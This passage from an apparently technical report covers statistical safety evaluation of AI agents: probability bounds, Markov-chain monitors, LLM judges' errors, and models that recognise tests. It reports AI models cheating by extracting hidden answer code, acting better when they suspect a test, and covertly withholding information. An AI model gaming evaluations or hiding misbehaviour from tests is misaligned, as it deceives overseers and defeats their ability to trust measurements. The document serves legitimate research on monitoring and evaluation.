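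Both certificates show that a model is unsafe. If a model rarely produces harmful text, a sample may contain none, and the lower limit on the probability of harm is then zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that steers generation towards harmful outputs, which raises the lower limit while keeping it valid. This can prove that some risk exists, but a claim that the model is safe needs an upper limit.

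### A Markov chain learned from logs

A surrogate can also replace the agent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor, first released as Pro2Guard, that predicts violations using a Markov chain learned from the agent's logs. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the program counts how often the agent moves from one state to another in the logs. In the paper's example, the robot turned the stove on after 31 of 184 visits to the starting state, so that move has a probability of 16.8%. The PRISM model checker then calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, and the monitor intervenes if that probability is too low.

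A favourable result from the chain is not evidence of safety if the conditions chosen to define its states don't separate dangerous situations from safe ones. For example, a chain for the payment agent might have a single "confirmed" state that covers both an agent about to pay Ana, whom the user has approved, and one about to pay Ben, whom the user has not. If payments from this state are nearly always proper in the logs, the chain assigns a low risk to both.

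The logs may also lack the dangerous move. ProbGuard learns each chain from 30 logs, and a move that occurs in 1% of logs has a 74% chance of being absent from all 30. For the household robot, ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary observation of every permitted move. After 30 visits to a state with three permitted moves, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. This avoids wrongly treating the move as impossible, but the 3% comes from the imaginary observation, so it isn't evidence about the robot.

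They calculate that guaranteeing the household chains' probabilities to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 logs. They say they used 30 logs to test whether the warnings are useful, and that even the full guarantee would not cover badly chosen conditions.

The monitor reduced unsafe behaviour considerably, at a cost:

| Monitor | Unsafe | Task completed |
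|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warns the model if the probability of staying safe is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops the robot if the probability of staying safe is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

With the stopping monitor, about 87% of tasks apparently ended incomplete but without a violation. A monitor that blocked every task would reduce violations to zero, so the unsafe rate means little without the completion rate. The warning cut violations by about two thirds while keeping most of the robot's usefulness.

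### A model as judge

For requirements with no agreed formula, such as "the agent does not mislead the customer", developers often use another language model as a judge, which reads the log and gives a verdict. The judge is then a surrogate for the requirement. A pass can be meaningless if the judge gives false passes, approving runs that violate the requirement.

Suppose an agent violates the requirement in 50 of 1,000 runs and the judge passes 40% of the violations. The judge flags 30 runs, so the measured violation rate is 3% instead of 5%. If the permitted rate is 4%, the agent is wrongly approved.

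Judges also raise false alarms. If this one also flags 2% of the good runs, that adds 19 false alarms and brings the measured rate to 4.9%. This is close to the true 5% only because the 19 false alarms nearly cancel the 20 missed violations. For a better agent with 10 violations in 1,000 runs, the same judge flags 6 violations and about 20 good runs, a rate of 2.6%. The measured rate therefore falls by only about half when the true rate falls from 5% to 1%.

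Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the general relation. If c is the share of violations the judge catches and f is the share of good runs it flags, then

measured rate = f + (c − f) × true rate

and therefore

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

With c = 0.6 and f = 0.02, a measured rate of 4.9% gives a true rate of 5%. People have to label some runs to find c and f, and those runs often contain too few violations to estimate c well.

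*Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for agents, shows how uncertain c, the share of violations a judge catches, can be. Its grading program applies fixed checks to the parameters of tool calls. The paper reports that a language-model judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations the program found, or 44%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 25% to 65%. If such a judge flagged 3% of runs and raised no false alarms, the true violation rate could be anywhere from 4% to 8.6%. The judge had seen every tool call and the code of the checks, and giving it the server's logs did not help. A rule that a program can check, such as the payment rule, should therefore not be left to a judge.

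Feng and colleagues combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judged runs, and raise the standard for approval to allow for uncertainty in c and f. Their example uses 100 human labels and 10,000 judged runs. If 5% of runs fail, the 100 labelled runs contain about five failures. A judge that catches 56% of failures has a 5% chance of catching all five. The estimate of c would then be 100%, and the printed formula would make no allowance for its uncertainty.

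False passes also weaken the zero-failure bound. If the judge makes no errors, 688 passes with no failures show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the judge catches only 56% of failures, the same result shows only that the rate is below 1.8%, and if it catches none, the result gives no bound.

Zhang and colleagues found something close to the last case in an agent that takes food and drink orders, which they studied at the company that makes it. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers found 23 defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the judge's scores, although the paper's title attributes the problem to the judge.

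The judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the confirmation step or the contents of the cart. The scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 were recorded under brand voice. None affected the gate, because the judge's scores were not connected to it, so a better judge alone would not have changed the result.

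A judge can also err mostly by raising false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human reviewer checked a judge's verdicts on 855 answers from agents with a memory of earlier tasks. The judge missed 2 violations and raised 112 false alarms, so the violation rate was 34% by its verdicts and 21% by the reviewer's. Judges differ too much for one correction to work for all of them. Even a single judge may err more often on one agent than on another, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify any use of the same c and f for several models.

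Human labels are not a perfect standard either. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people independently labelled each of 160 agent logs as safe or unsafe and agreed on 128. The judge, GPT-5.4, matched 109 of those 128. The two people disagreed on the other 32 logs, probably because the requirement was too vague, and correcting for the judge's errors cannot fix that.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

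A performance result can depend on the property's definition even if nobody disputes what the agent did. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

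| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval around 11.3 hours excludes the other two estimates because it reflects chance variation under one scoring rule but not the effect of choosing a different rule.

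Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, measures how often the model finishes a task within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the result by any means. Excluding attempts that involved cheating is less neutral than it seems, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

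METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success and raises the two lower estimates.

### Models that recognise a test

Every statistical bound in this report assumes that the system behaves in use as it does when tested. A language model may violate this assumption because, unlike an aircraft's image network, it can sometimes infer from the text it reads that it is being tested, for instance when a company's files are implausibly tidy. It may then behave better than it otherwise would.

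Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the runs it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly identifies 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in use. More test runs only tighten the bound around 0.2%. Reweighting the runs doesn't help either, because the evaluator doesn't know which ones the model classified as real use.

There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects measurements of its behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes training OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning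 that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. Such figures are hard to interpret because a model may recognise a test without saying so, and any suspicion it does voice may not affect its behaviour.

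METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of being evaluated. But METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A lower violation rate is therefore not clear evidence of improvement, and METR says that pre-release tests cannot settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

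One way to make tests more realistic is to take a stored conversation with a real user, remove the earlier model's last answer and have the new model write its own. This works well for single answers but is harder for agents, because the evaluator must simulate how tools would respond to actions the earlier model never took, and a poor simulation may reveal to the new model that it is being tested.

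Another reply is to check the logs of actual use, which come from the operating distribution by definition. In the example above, 1,000 such logs would contain about 20 violations, compared with the two expected from the tests. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of its internal deployments with revealing relevant incidents. But this method finds violations only after they have happened, so it works best when the first users are the developer's own staff and the agent can't yet do much damage.

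Ordering rules, such as the payment rule, are especially useful here because a program can check them on every log without a judge. If every payment has to pass through the program, and the program blocks those that lack a matching confirmation, the payment rule holds even if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.
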